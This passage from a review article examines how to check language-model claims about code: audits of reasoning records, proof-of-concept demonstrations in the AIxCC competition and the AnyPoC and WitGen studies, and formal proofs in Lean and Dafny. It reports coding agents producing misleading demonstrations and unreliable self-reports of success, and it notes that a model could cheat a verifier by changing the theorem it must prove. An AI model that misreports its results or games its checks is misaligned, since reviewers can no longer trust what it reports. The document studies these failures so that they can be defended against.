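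The audit is least dependable when checking for unsupported assumptions and alias errors, because VERA still relies on a model for those checks. With GPT-4.1 as the model, it caught 20% to 47% of planted assumptions and 17% to 33% of alias errors. With Mistral Large, it caught at least 90% of the assumptions and 50% to 100% of the alias errors, though some of the alias percentages seem to be based on only a few records. This weakness matters because the mistake about `cache_remove` began as an unsupported assumption.

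The test gives little evidence of how often VERA raises a false alarm on a sound record, because Hu and colleagues counted false alarms only on records with an error planted for some other stage, and started where possible from records that VERA had already passed. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a better test in medicine, which plants single errors, such as a tenfold change in a dose, alongside 60 harmless edits, such as an extra zero at the end of a decimal. If a judge flags the harmless edits, it is reacting to changes rather than errors.

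### Correct and incorrect verdicts fail alike

Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on records that six models had each written about roughly 1,650 functions. Records with correct verdicts did not contain fewer errors than those with incorrect verdicts, though we would expect them to if sound reasoning leads to correct verdicts.

| Stage | Correct verdicts with an error | Incorrect verdicts with an error |
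|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | 51% | 48% |
| 3. Paths | 23% | 22% |
| 5. Trace coverage | 31% | 31% |
| 6. State changes | 39% | 39% |
| 8. Verdict | 64% | 59% |

A reviewer learns almost nothing from VERA's result about whether a verdict is correct. In stage 8, 36% of correct verdicts and 41% of incorrect ones passed, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. If 60% of all verdicts were correct, about 57% of those that passed stage 8 would be correct.

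Hu and colleagues take these figures to show that models are often right for the wrong reasons. That is probably part of the explanation, because models did little better than guessing in the manual audit, and there is no reason to expect better reasoning behind a lucky guess than behind an unlucky one.

Another possibility is that many flags mark omissions in the record rather than errors in reasoning. In Stage 1, the record should list every variable and operation in the extract that relates to memory. A human expert explaining one use-after-free would leave out unrelated pointers, and the explanation would be just as sound. Stage 5 failures were also concentrated in functions with more loops and more null-pointer checks. Such functions are harder to reason about, but they also give the model more to write down, so it has more chances to leave something out.

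Sparse records can cause the opposite problem, because VERA can only check what the model wrote. Nemotron 3 Nano failed to produce a readable record in about a quarter of its attempts, yet it had the lowest stage 5 error rate of the six models, at 11%. Experts could separate false reasoning from omissions by reading a sample of the flagged records, but the paper reports no such review.

Some flags clearly mark bad reasoning. In one record, Sonnet 5 set a pointer to null, used it in the next step, and reported that the function had no null-pointer problem. Stage 8 caught the contradiction, but a model judge found no error and praised the analysis for tracing all the relevant paths.

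Hu and colleagues also report that model judges reading free-form explanations missed 87% of the errors that VERA found. This figure depends on every VERA flag being a real error. According to the paper, VERA audited the structured records, while the judges read prose that the same models had written in response to a different prompt, so an omission in the record was not necessarily an error in the prose.

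The 87% also appears inconsistent with the paper's agreement figures. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, both methods found errors in 32% of cases and disagreed in 61%. Even if VERA found the error in every disagreement, GPT-4.1 would have missed only 61 of every 93 cases where VERA found one, or 66%. The same calculation gives at most 78% for DeepSeek-V3 and 59% for Mistral Large.

Other agreement figures imply that the stages run by program found an error in at least 91% of cases. All six models wrongly called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, and VERA found an error in 98% of those cases, but this is less impressive given how often it finds errors overall. A team that rejected every flagged report would discard nearly all reports, including ones with correct verdicts. VERA is more useful for finding the particular claim that a reviewer should look up.

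### Training a model to connect its steps

Lu and colleagues, who reported that 30.3% of correct verdicts had flawed reasoning, tried to change how the model reasons. Their method, DAGVUL, trains a model to write its reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step.

The graph has three kinds of step. A starting step states a literal fact from the code. An intermediate step draws an inference, cites by number the steps it depends on, and names the type of analysis it uses. A final step either confirms a vulnerability or concludes that some check makes the code safe. The model may write a step only after the steps it depends on.

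For the function with the 64-byte name buffer, the starting steps could be that the buffer holds 64 bytes, that the user supplies the name, and that the length check covers only the email address. An intermediate step would cite all three as grounds for concluding that a long name can overflow the buffer. The final step would be the conclusion that the function is vulnerable.

To create training examples, the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 real vulnerabilities and patches, along with their known causes. The model wrote reasoning for each one, and the researchers discarded reasoning that followed the supplied material too closely. DeepSeek-R1 converted the rest into graphs. Fixed rules removed steps that did not lead to the conclusion and rejected graphs in which an inference behind a "vulnerable" conclusion cited no earlier step. This left 8,157 graphs, about half of them for patched code.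 Two of the researchers read 200 and found none invalid.

Two models with 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate these graphs. In a second stage, they wrote 16 attempts for each piece of code, and training favoured the attempts with the highest reward:

R = ω₁ · δ_close + ω₂ · δ_final

The weights ω₁ and ω₂ set how much each part counts. A program computes δ_close by testing whether every chain of steps from a starting fact reaches a conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 supplies δ_final by judging whether the conclusion agrees with the reference. So the program checks only the structure of the argument, and nothing separately checks whether the starting facts are true. If a 32-byte buffer is listed as 64 bytes in one step, the graph can still get the full δ_close score.

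Lu and colleagues tested the result on 57 vulnerable and 57 patched functions, after removing code that shared commits with the training data. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B when the prompt didn't name a type of weakness, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Vulnerabilities found with the right cause | False alarms | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 44 | 33 | 65.7% |
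| Trained on ordinary reasoning | 49 | 46 | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary reasoning | 36 | 31 | 58.1% |
| DAGVUL without the reward for shape | 33 | 12 | 64.7% |
| DAGVUL | 33 | 3 | 71.0% |

DAGVUL found fewer vulnerabilities than any of the methods that used ordinary reasoning, but it raised hardly any false alarms. That trade might suit a team that already has more reports than it can read, but probably not one looking for every flaw in a critical program. The reward for shape seems to have helped limit false alarms, since removing it quadrupled them without changing the number of vulnerabilities found. Asking the untrained model for a graph lowered its score to 60.4%, so the format alone didn't help here.

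How DAGVUL compares with larger models depends on the prompt. When the prompt named the weakness, DAGVUL on a Llama model scored 78.9%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score of 76.1%. Without that information, which a reviewer of new code seldom has, DAGVUL scored 61.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.6%.

DAGVUL's published reasoning F1 of 77.5% on Qwen3-8B, with the weakness named, seems too high. Its recall of 72.09% matches 31 of 43 vulnerable functions, and no whole number out of 57 gives that figure. The scoring rules leave out responses without a usable conclusion, which would account for the missing 14 functions. Counting those 14 as failures would lower the F1 to about 66%.

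Training raised the share of graphs in which every chain reached a conclusion from 33% to 73% for Qwen and from 45% to 68% for Llama. Lu and colleagues also graded incomplete graphs, as long as they contained a readable conclusion. They don't report whether the complete graphs were right more often, which a reviewer would need to know before trusting a report because its graph is complete.

### When a true record leaves out the important fact

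A record can pass every comparison with the code and still support a wrong verdict. Sistla and colleagues describe a short C function that returns `x[index]` if `index` is less than `len`, the size of the buffer. When asked whether the access was safe, a model answered that the code checks `index` against `len` first. This is true, and a program could confirm it. But `index` may be negative, in which case the function reads memory before the start of the buffer.

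Comparing that claim with the source won't reveal the gap. The checker needs its own list of what a safe access requires, including a lower limit on `index`, just as the conference organiser in the earlier example wrote down the requirements before asking any questions. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) takes this approach to memory safety. It treats each access and each free as imposing a condition that must be shown to hold, and argues that the language model shouldn't decide whether those conditions are met.

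VERA's first stage does some of this by making its own list of operations from the code, but the list can include only what is in the extract. Ugare and Chandra describe a model that could search the whole project and still missed relevant code. It carefully traced five functions and found an input that seemed to cause trouble, but it never looked at the later code that already handled that input, so its confident, detailed answer was wrong.

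Resource leaks show the same problem on a larger scale. To establish that a program never releases a file or a connection, someone has to follow every path on which it could, and some of those paths continue outside the function. In Hu and colleagues' tests, models flagged 75% of the functions that had such a leak and 73% of those that didn't. Some records substituted invented operations for the missing code, and VERA could detect these. But if a record correctly states that the extract contains no release, VERA finds no error, and an analyst still has to search the rest of the project for a release.

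## What shows that a reported bug is real?

Running a program includes the code that an extract leaves out. If a program reads memory it has already freed whenever someone opens a particular file, the bug is real, even if the model that supplied the file misunderstood the code. To check the bug, a reviewer needs to run the program again with that file and have a person or tool that did not write the claim observe the result.

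For memory errors in C, the evidence often comes from AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program during compilation and stops it at an invalid read or write. Other bugs need other evidence, such as response times. *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities*, a post by the security-testing company XBOW, describes an AI agent that suspected an SQL injection in the mail-synchronisation server Z-Push. An SQL injection is a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as a database command. XBOW's system timed the server's responses to test requests and to harmless ones, and reported the flaw only after finding a consistent difference.

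Timing also exposed a bug in Firefox. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a short test that negates the text "2147483648" 200,000 times. This took 165 milliseconds, compared with 5 milliseconds for "42". The browser's answers were right, so a crash detector would not have caught the bug.

A failing test can also show that a reported bug is real, but only if it fails because of that bug. In *Can LLMs Demystify Bug Reports?* (2023), ChatGPT wrote tests from bug reports. It produced runnable tests for 50% of the reports, but valid tests for only 30%.

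### From suspicion to patch

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) wrote this kind of evidence into its rules. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. DARPA (2025) valued the final at $8.5 million. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven systems ran for about 143 hours on C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most of the flaws were new variations on old ones, so a model couldn't just recall them from its training data.

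The official scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) sets out what happens to a suspected flaw:

1. **Suspicion.** The system picks out a possible flaw by any method it likes, such as having a model read the code or running the program on large numbers of generated inputs (fuzzing).
2. **Input.** The system submits the exact bytes that trigger the flaw and names a harness, a small program that feeds those bytes to part of the project.
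3. **Run.** The organisers' machines repeat the run. The crash has to recur reliably, and the fault has to lie in the project and not in the harness.
4. **Duplicates.** The organisers group inputs that exercise the same flaw, partly by comparing the crashes and partly by using patches designed for particular flaws. Each system scores once per flaw.
5. **Patch.** If the system also submits a patch, the organisers apply it, rebuild the project, run its functional tests and try the known inputs for that flaw again, including those from rival teams. Every crash has to stop.

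Removing duplicates matters because a machine can produce inputs that trigger bugs much faster than people can review them. One finalist, Lacrosse, generated over 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw before its system ran out of resources. A maintainer who received each input as a separate report would have had over 1,200 valid reports of the same bug.

A reproducible crash earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6, with earlier submissions earning more. A written explanation earned nothing directly. The systems also had to judge 13 vulnerability reports that the organisers sent, some of them false, and justify each verdict in writing. The guide did not allow an empty justification, but the points depended only on whether the verdict was right and how soon it arrived.

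### A patch as a test of the explanation

A crash shows that something is wrong, but not that the model's explanation is right. AIxCC's rules include a way to test part of the explanation by running code. A system can submit a "bundle", a claim that a particular patch repairs the flaw that a particular input triggers. A correct pairing earns up to 4 extra points, and a wrong one loses points. One team, Fuzzing Brain, ended with a negative bundle score on the Java projects.

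This would have caught the mistake in the `sprintf` case. With a witness for the out-of-bounds read, a developer who had replaced `sprintf` could have rerun the program and seen that the read still happened in `strncpy`. Unlike the written explanation, the patch lets a computer test the claim about the root cause.

A patch can also stop a crash without properly fixing the flaw. AIxCC's guide forbids, for example, fixing a double free by deleting every call that frees memory. Functional tests catch some bad patches, but they may not cover what a patch broke. When Zhang and colleagues tried two patching agents on the competition's flaws, they had two people read each patch that passed the automatic checks, because it could still be wrong.

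AIxCC also penalised inaccurate submissions, though gently. The organisers multiplied a system's score on each project by

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A system with r = 0.9 lost almost nothing, one with r = 0.5 lost 6%, and one with r = 0.4 lost 13%. Few maintainers would be so patient with a tool that was wrong half the time. Even so, the penalty decided second place. Theori lost 16.3 points and finished with 210.7, behind Trail of Bits with 219.4. Without penalties, Theori would have led by 227.0 to 220.0. Trail of Bits (2025) gives the prizes for second and third place as $3 million and $1.5 million.

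### When a model writes the demonstration and reports the result

AIxCC supplied harnesses and planted flaws that could crash them. A model's report on an ordinary project usually comes with neither a harness nor a flaw known to crash one, so someone has to build a demonstration that the bug is real. One shortcut is to give the report to a coding agent and ask for a proof of concept.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 192 reports about seven large projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and SQLite. Half described real bugs and half were false. The agents could run commands and were told to say so if a demonstration was impossible. The researchers checked every demonstration by hand.

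They compared Claude Code and Codex with AnyPoC, their own system, which uses the same agents and models but divides the work into three roles:

- An analyser compares the report with the code and documentation. One report claimed that copying zero bytes from a null pointer was an error in the Rust language. The analyser found that the language's documentation had changed on this point, and rejected the report.
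- A generator writes a demonstration, debugs it, runs it again and saves the logs. It may give up at any stage.
- A checker works in a fresh workspace and does not see the generator's reasoning. It writes down what signal would show the bug, runs the demonstration itself and looks for that signal. It also asks whether a real user or attacker could bring the situation about.

In one case, a report claimed that a program cut a 64-bit number down to 32 bits. The checker decided that a real bug should set off a detector for undefined behaviour. After running the demonstration in several settings and seeing no undefined behaviour error, the checker rejected the report.

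The table shows how often each system offered a demonstration, good or bad. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Offered for 96 true reports | Offered for 96 false reports | Likelihood ratio | Valid demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.5) | 94 | 92 | 1.02 | 43 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 68 | 14 | 4.9 | 62 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 87 | 82 | 1.06 | 47 |
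| AnyPoC with Codex | 63 | 4 | 16 | 61 |

A plain agent's claim to have demonstrated a bug therefore provides about as much evidence that the bug is real as the convincing text in the earlier invented example, which had a ratio of 1.06. The agent wrote the claim, the script and the account of what the script did, so there was no independent observer. When Claude Code was run twice to match AnyPoC's cost of about $5 per report, it produced 366 demonstrations for people to inspect, compared with AnyPoC's 82, but AnyPoC produced more valid ones.

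The comparison favours AnyPoC somewhat, because 48 of the false reports came from a pool that AnyPoC had already rejected. The other 96 reports, true and false, came from the projects' public bug trackers, so they avoid this problem. On these reports, the two versions of AnyPoC together rejected 87 of 96 false reports, while the plain agents rejected 11. AnyPoC's advantage in demonstrating real bugs was smaller there. It produced 50 valid demonstrations, compared with 41 from the plain agents.

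In AnyPoC, a model still does much of the filtering by reading code. On average, the analyser made 72% of the correct rejections before anything ran, the generator made 21%, and the checker made 7%. A misreading by the analyser can discard a real bug, but it can't get a false report accepted, because an accepted report still needs a working demonstration. The Codex version rejected more reports at the analyser stage and also lost more of the real ones.

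### Counts from real projects

Zhao and colleagues also used AnyPoC to look for new bugs in 12 projects. A simple model-based reporter produced about 2,700 candidate reports, and three of the researchers, working with AnyPoC, reduced them to 121 bugs. Developers have confirmed 108 of these and fixed 92. The other 13 await an answer. The projects adopted 46 of the demonstrations as permanent tests. In two further cases, developers said the behaviour was intended, and they improved the documentation.

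These are good results for bugs in heavily tested software, but the paper doesn't report how many reports passed AnyPoC's checker and then failed the researchers' own review. The 108 confirmations therefore don't show how often a demonstration from AnyPoC can be trusted without further review.

AI companies run similar searches. Zhao and colleagues mention Google's Big Sleep, OpenAI's Codex Security and the security review in Anthropic's Claude Code, and give counts for a campaign by Anthropic. Six security firms sorted through 1,900 potential findings, which led to 97 fixed vulnerabilities as of May 2026. Zhao and colleagues contrast the six firms with their own team of three, but the comparison is loose because Anthropic was looking only for vulnerabilities, while the team's 121 bugs include ordinary logic errors and slow code. The count of 97 also doesn't measure accuracy, since a finding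 can be correct and still await a fix.

### Testing a claim about part of a program

Sometimes a model is given only one function, and building the whole project would be slow or impossible. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what it means for a claim about such a fragment to be true.

They give the example of a short C function that stores a structure's field `a` in a pointer, fills the structure with zeros, and returns the first number the pointer points to. Whether the function always returns zero depends on how `a` is declared, which the fragment doesn't show. If `a` is an array inside the structure, the zeros overwrite it and the function returns zero. If `a` is a pointer to memory elsewhere, the numbers there don't change, so the function may return something else.

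Liu and colleagues call a full program built around the fragment a completion. Write f for the fragment and M(f) for the set of completions that count as admissible. A claim that the fragment has a bug and a claim that it is safe then mean different things:

- "f has a bug" is true if at least one runnable program in M(f) has the bug.
- "f is safe" is true if every runnable program in M(f) is safe.

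Whether a reported bug is real depends on what M(f) contains. An AI-written report to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, claimed that a call to `strcpy` could overflow a 40-byte buffer. Before that call, the code calls another function that returns a piece of text and its length, and it stops if the length is 40 or more. If the length is accurate, no overflow is possible. But a completion could include a version of that other function that returns 40 letters with no end marker and gives their length as 20, and the resulting program would compile and overflow the buffer.

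Few developers would accept this as evidence against curl, because no sensible function misreports the length of its own output. A realistic completion has to do what the missing code is evidently meant to do. No compiler can test for that, and conventions have exceptions (`strncpy`, for example, may leave text without an end marker). Liu and colleagues leave the decision to the model, which has to build a completion that it rates as plausible. When they showed GPT-5 the completion with the false length, the model rejected it.

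The tool WitGen has the model write the missing code and an input, using its own judgment of what is plausible. WitGen then compiles and runs the result, and an outside checker such as AddressSanitizer, rather than the model, determines whether the claimed error occurred. If it did not, the model may revise the code it wrote, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The researchers ran WitGen with GPT-5.4 and allowed at most three attempts. They tested it on 50 real vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, 12 AI-written reports that curl's developers had rejected, and 30 small programming exercises, half of which contained a real error. The 12 reports came from a public list of 49, and the researchers left out reports that named no location or described code that didn't exist.

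| Claims | Number | WitGen produced a failing program | No failing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerabilities | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| Reports that curl rejected | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Exercises with an error | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Exercises without an error | 15 | 7 | 8 |

The paper's table lists the 4 and the 7 as "unrealistic" witnesses, but that label depends on already knowing that the claims were false. A reviewer with a new report would see only that a program had failed. For the real vulnerabilities and the curl reports, a failing program was about 2.6 times as likely when the report was true as when it was false. That is useful evidence, but much weaker than a demonstration on the real software should be.

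The model's plausibility judgments did improve the results. When the researchers told WitGen to accept any completion that compiled, it "demonstrated" 10 of the 12 rejected reports instead of 4. When they added facts about how curl uses each function, it demonstrated none. They wrote those facts knowing why the reports were wrong, so the zero doesn't predict how WitGen would do on new reports. It does suggest that a maintainer can check a doubtful witness by reading the code the model had to invent and looking for anything like it in the real project.

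### How a demonstration can mislead

One of the four remaining curl reports concerned `storebuffer`, a helper function that writes one character and moves a pointer forward. WitGen wrote a program that sets aside one byte and calls the function twice. When the program ran, AddressSanitizer correctly reported an overflow, but the bug was in WitGen's program. The developers had rejected the report because curl calls the function only after checking that there is room.

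Zhao and colleagues found similar problems when they checked the agents' demonstrations. Some scripts never ran the project and only imitated its behaviour in a separate program. Others called internal functions directly, supplied invalid data or needed an unrealistic set-up, even though a real bug would have been reachable through normal use. Still others failed with an error unrelated to the report. Any of these scripts can produce an alarming log, so a reviewer should check what the script runs before reading its output.

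A demonstration may also assume conditions that never arise. Another rejected report described two threads changing curl's list of cookies at the same time, so that one could use memory the other had freed. The bug is real in a program that does this, but curl's developers replied that separate runs of curl do not share the list. A third report required the current time to exceed the largest signed 64-bit number. Liu and colleagues point out that a completion could define time as a 65-bit number, which the C standard permits, though no modern system does so.

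Security claims also depend on who can supply the input. A demonstration that first edits a server's configuration file relies on the attacker already controlling the server. AIxCC's rule that the fault must lie in the project's code doesn't establish who can supply the input, because a harness may pass bytes to a function that outsiders can't reach in the finished product.

A crash need not be a vulnerability, so a report needs separate evidence that an attacker can use it. A program that crashes when its owner gives it a damaged file has a bug, but the bug may affect only the owner. Of the 121 bugs that Zhao and colleagues found, two have received CVE numbers, though many of the others were never claimed to be security bugs and some may get numbers later.

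The input supplied as proof can also trigger a different bug from the one in the report. For example, a model may describe an overflow in one function and supply a file that crashes another. A reviewer can compare the line flagged by the memory-error detector with the line given in the report. The two may differ even when the report is right, since a program can corrupt memory in one place and fail in another. When they differ, applying the proposed fix and running the input again is a better test.

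### When nobody can produce a witness

A missing demonstration is weaker evidence that a reported bug is false than a working one is that the bug is real. WitGen failed to demonstrate 7 of the 50 real vulnerabilities. AnyPoC with Claude Code produced no demonstration for 110 of the 192 reports, and 28 of those 110 described real bugs. With Codex, it produced none for 125 reports, and 33 of those described real bugs. In both cases, about a quarter of the reports without a demonstration were true, compared with half of all reports in the test.

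In ordinary use, where most reports are false, a smaller share of the rejected reports would be real, but the number of real bugs lost could still be large. Partway through their search, Zhao and colleagues had 1,214 candidate reports, of which 48 were true. They drew 48 of the rejected reports at random and judged them all invalid. If 6% of the rejected reports had been real, a sample of that size would still have contained none of them about one time in twenty. That 6% would be around 70 bugs, more than the search had found by then.

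Some flaws are also much harder to trigger than to see. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer for up to six hours on each of the competition's harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, and repeated this three times. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They say this is partly because Java projects often expect a well-formed document and reject random bytes before they reach the flaw. A reviewer who took six hours without a finding as a sign of safety would have been wrong about the 29 flaws the fuzzer missed.

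AIxCC's rules allowed teams to submit a patch without a crashing input, and the patch could score if it stopped crashes that other teams or the organisers had found. Three of the finalist systems could submit such patches, to cover flaws that were obvious in the code but hard to trigger. The three teams considered these patches risky and held them back. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes, and Lacrosse's waited until half an hour before the deadline.

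Strictly requiring a witness limited how many points a team could earn on the 13 reports that the organisers sent out. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, called a report correct only if it matched a crash that its system had already produced, and otherwise gave no answer, so it could earn nothing on the five false reports. The team 42-b3yond-6ug asked a model to judge each report and looked for a matching crash only when the model was unsure. It scored 9.7 points to Team Atlanta's 6.0, but 13 reports are too few to rank the two methods, and system failures affected many of the scores.

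## What can support a verdict that code is safe or correct?

In December 2025, Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* described a failed bug fix. Vendetect, a tool that compares two Git repositories to find copied code, crashed when a developer ran it. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself) and submitted a detailed bug report and a rewrite. Deep recursion can crash a Python program, so the explanation seemed plausible even to the engineer who had written the function. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests failed.

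The function was fine. The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, and a Mac's file system treats such names as the same by default, so Git reported an error. Vendetect printed that error with a stack trace, which made the error look like a bug in Vendetect.

One crashing input can prove that a program has a fault, but stopping that crash doesn't prove that the fix is correct, because "correct" and "safe" are claims about every input. The engineer also asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to an integer. All three wrote the same code, and none noticed that the two versions can behave differently. With 32-bit integers, they can differ only when the input is 2,147,483,647. Python returns the next number, while the C standard allows anything to happen. Nobody can tell from the code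 alone whether the difference matters, because that depends on what the original programmer intended.

### Checking a proof instead of the program

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with each answer, like the two integers that accompany a greatest common divisor in the earlier example. The user checks each answer using its certificate, so nobody has to show that the program is always right. This suits calculations but is less useful for a server that strangers can reach, because the team needs to know before starting the server that no future request can exploit it.

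Proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, lets a user check a program before running it. The program's producer also supplies a proof that it obeys the user's safety rules, such as never writing outside its own memory, and the user runs a small checker on both. The user doesn't need to trust the producer, because the checker rejects a proof that doesn't fit the program. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *P³* that language models can now take the producer's role, which leaves finding the proof as the hard part.

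Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people can write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A short core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it. Mathematicians also use Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of which included Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

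A model that can edit the whole file could cheat by changing the theorem it has to prove. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, prevent this by freezing everything up to and including the theorem statement, so the model can change only the proof. They ignore the model's report of success and use a separate program to check that the file compiles, that it doesn't contain `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), and that the proof uses only axioms from an approved list.

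### One function from specification to proof

Li and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. One way to write it is to compare the first number, x, with the largest of the rest:

max([x]) = x

max([x, rest]) = x if x ≥ max(rest), and max(rest) otherwise

The specification is that, for every non-empty list L, max(L) must be in L and no number in L may be greater than max(L).

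The proof starts with the shortest lists and works up:

1. **One number.** The function returns x, which is in the list, and nothing in the list is greater.
2. **A longer list.** Assume that both parts hold for the rest of the list, and call its largest number m. If x ≥ m, the function returns x, which is in the list and is at least as large as m and therefore as everything else. Otherwise, it returns m, which is in the list, is greater than x, and is at least as large as all the others.

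The first step covers lists of one number. The second extends the result to lists of two, three and so on, so that two short arguments cover infinitely many inputs. Lean's kernel checks that no case is missing and that every inequality follows. If the programmer had typed ≤ instead of ≥, the function would return 1 for the list [1, 2], and nobody could complete the second step.

The specification needs both parts. A function that returns the first number in the list satisfies the first part, and one that returns the sum of the numbers' absolute values satisfies the second. If the specification contained only one part, Lean would accept a proof that the corresponding wrong function meets it.

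A correct program can also be hard to prove correct. Li and colleagues compare this function with a shorter one that goes through the list and keeps a running maximum. The two always give the same answer, but the proof for the shorter one needs an extra statement about every possible starting value of the running maximum. A model that doesn't produce this statement will fail to prove a correct program, so a missing proof is only weak evidence of a bug. A proof that the program violates its specification is much better evidence, and Ganguly and colleagues' system also searches for such proofs.

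### How often models produce verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave off-the-shelf models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models did best in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds much of the proof automatically. Later studies used harder tasks. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to implement and verify 43 whole repositories in Lean, and *VeriContest* (2026) had models write the specification as well as the code and proof.

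| Study | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Code and proof from a specification | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (for Rust), 27% in Lean |
| Li and colleagues | Code and proof for 189 textbook-style tasks (VERINA), best model | 77% |
| Li and colleagues | Code and proof for 108 tasks from real libraries, best model | 22% |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Proof or refutation for the 189 VERINA tasks | 100% |
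| Ganguly and colleagues | Proof of 2,000 statements about translated Rust programs | 53% |
| Ye and colleagues | Code and proof for a whole repository, best agent | 63% (27 of 43) |
| *VeriContest* | Specification, code and proof for programming problems, best model | 7% |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but progress has been fast. When researchers introduced VERINA in 2025, their best result for proofs was 4.9% with one attempt per task. Later that year, the company Harmonic reported proving or refuting 96.8% of the tasks, according to Ganguly and colleagues. Ganguly and colleagues proved or refuted all of them in 2026 with a system that can split a proof among hundreds of agents. They didn't test the same model without that system, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the model.

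Some headline success rates also combine the results of several models. Bursuc and colleagues report that success on an older Dafny test, which asks models to restore missing proof hints, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% counts every task that at least one model solved, and the best single model solved about 89%.

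Large projects are harder partly because every piece has to succeed. Ye and colleagues' best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories. In *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 got the code right for 97.5% of problems, the specification for 57.2% and the proof for 13.8%.

These rates show how often a team could expect to get a proof. They don't affect how far the team could trust an accepted proof, which is just as trustworthy if the model that wrote it usually fails.

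### Proofs of the wrong statement

A verifier checks code against the formal specification, not against the original request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order, which a program can meet by always returning an empty list. Similarly, Claude's rewrite of Vendetect met the requirement that the program not crash.

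In another example, the English requirement is to remove the first element of an array. The formal contract says that the result equals the array from position 0 to the second-last position, so a program that meets it removes the last element instead. Amster and colleagues used 182 defective pairs of an English requirement and a Dafny contract, and the programs they belong to all still pass verification.

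Models make mistakes like these when they write specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify that two numbers have no common factor greater than 1. Its specification required only that the numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

Amster and colleagues tested how well models can detect a mismatch between a requirement and its formal statement. A model that has just read the requirement "sort a list" is biased toward reading the formal statement as a description of sorting. In their method, one model therefore translates the formal statement into English without being given the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. The table compares this method with a single model that is given both the requirement and the formal statement, along with the same advice about harmless rewrites and common errors.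 The acceptance rates are calculated from the published averages.

| Material | Method | Faithful statements accepted | Faulty statements accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny contracts for small programs | Single comparison | 86% | 8% | 11 |
| | Blind translation first | 92% | 5.5% | 17 |
| Lean statements of mathematics problems | Single comparison | 70% | 4% | 17 |
| | Blind translation first | 87% | 12% | 8 |

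Blind translation improved the average score in all four formal languages tested, but in Lean it did so by accepting more statements, both correct and faulty. It accepted nearly three times as many faulty statements as the single comparison did, so its approval was weaker evidence. A team mainly worried about wrong specifications might prefer the single comparison for Lean, even though it would reject about 30% of correct specifications. The Dafny programs were short textbook exercises with clear descriptions, and real requests are often much vaguer.

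In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, and gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. Without a specification, the model's patches passed the hidden tests in 85.0% of tasks. When the model wrote its own specification and verified its code against it, the rate was 83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verifier. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the rate rose to 94.0% to 96.2%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but most of it remained in comparison with runs where the model was told only the location.

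Ma and colleagues then had three models audit specifications that Opus 4.8 had written. On average, 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was describing too little of the required behaviour, for example by specifying one function correctly when the fix also involved others. An implementation can satisfy such a specification and still leave the issue unresolved.

The audit result is still useful evidence about the patch. Without seeing the patches or the test results, the auditors passed 49.5% of the specifications that accompanied successful patches and 7.7% of those that accompanied failed ones, a likelihood ratio of about 6.4.

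Researchers can also test a specification before using it. Li and colleagues run a library's original code and check that its results satisfy the specification, then change the code's behaviour and check that the specification rejects the new results. A specification that accepts them is too weak. Ye and colleagues also let agents submit formal proofs that no program could satisfy a given specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. These proofs exposed errors that manual review had missed, but they can't show that a satisfiable specification describes the intended behaviour.

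### What a proof takes for granted

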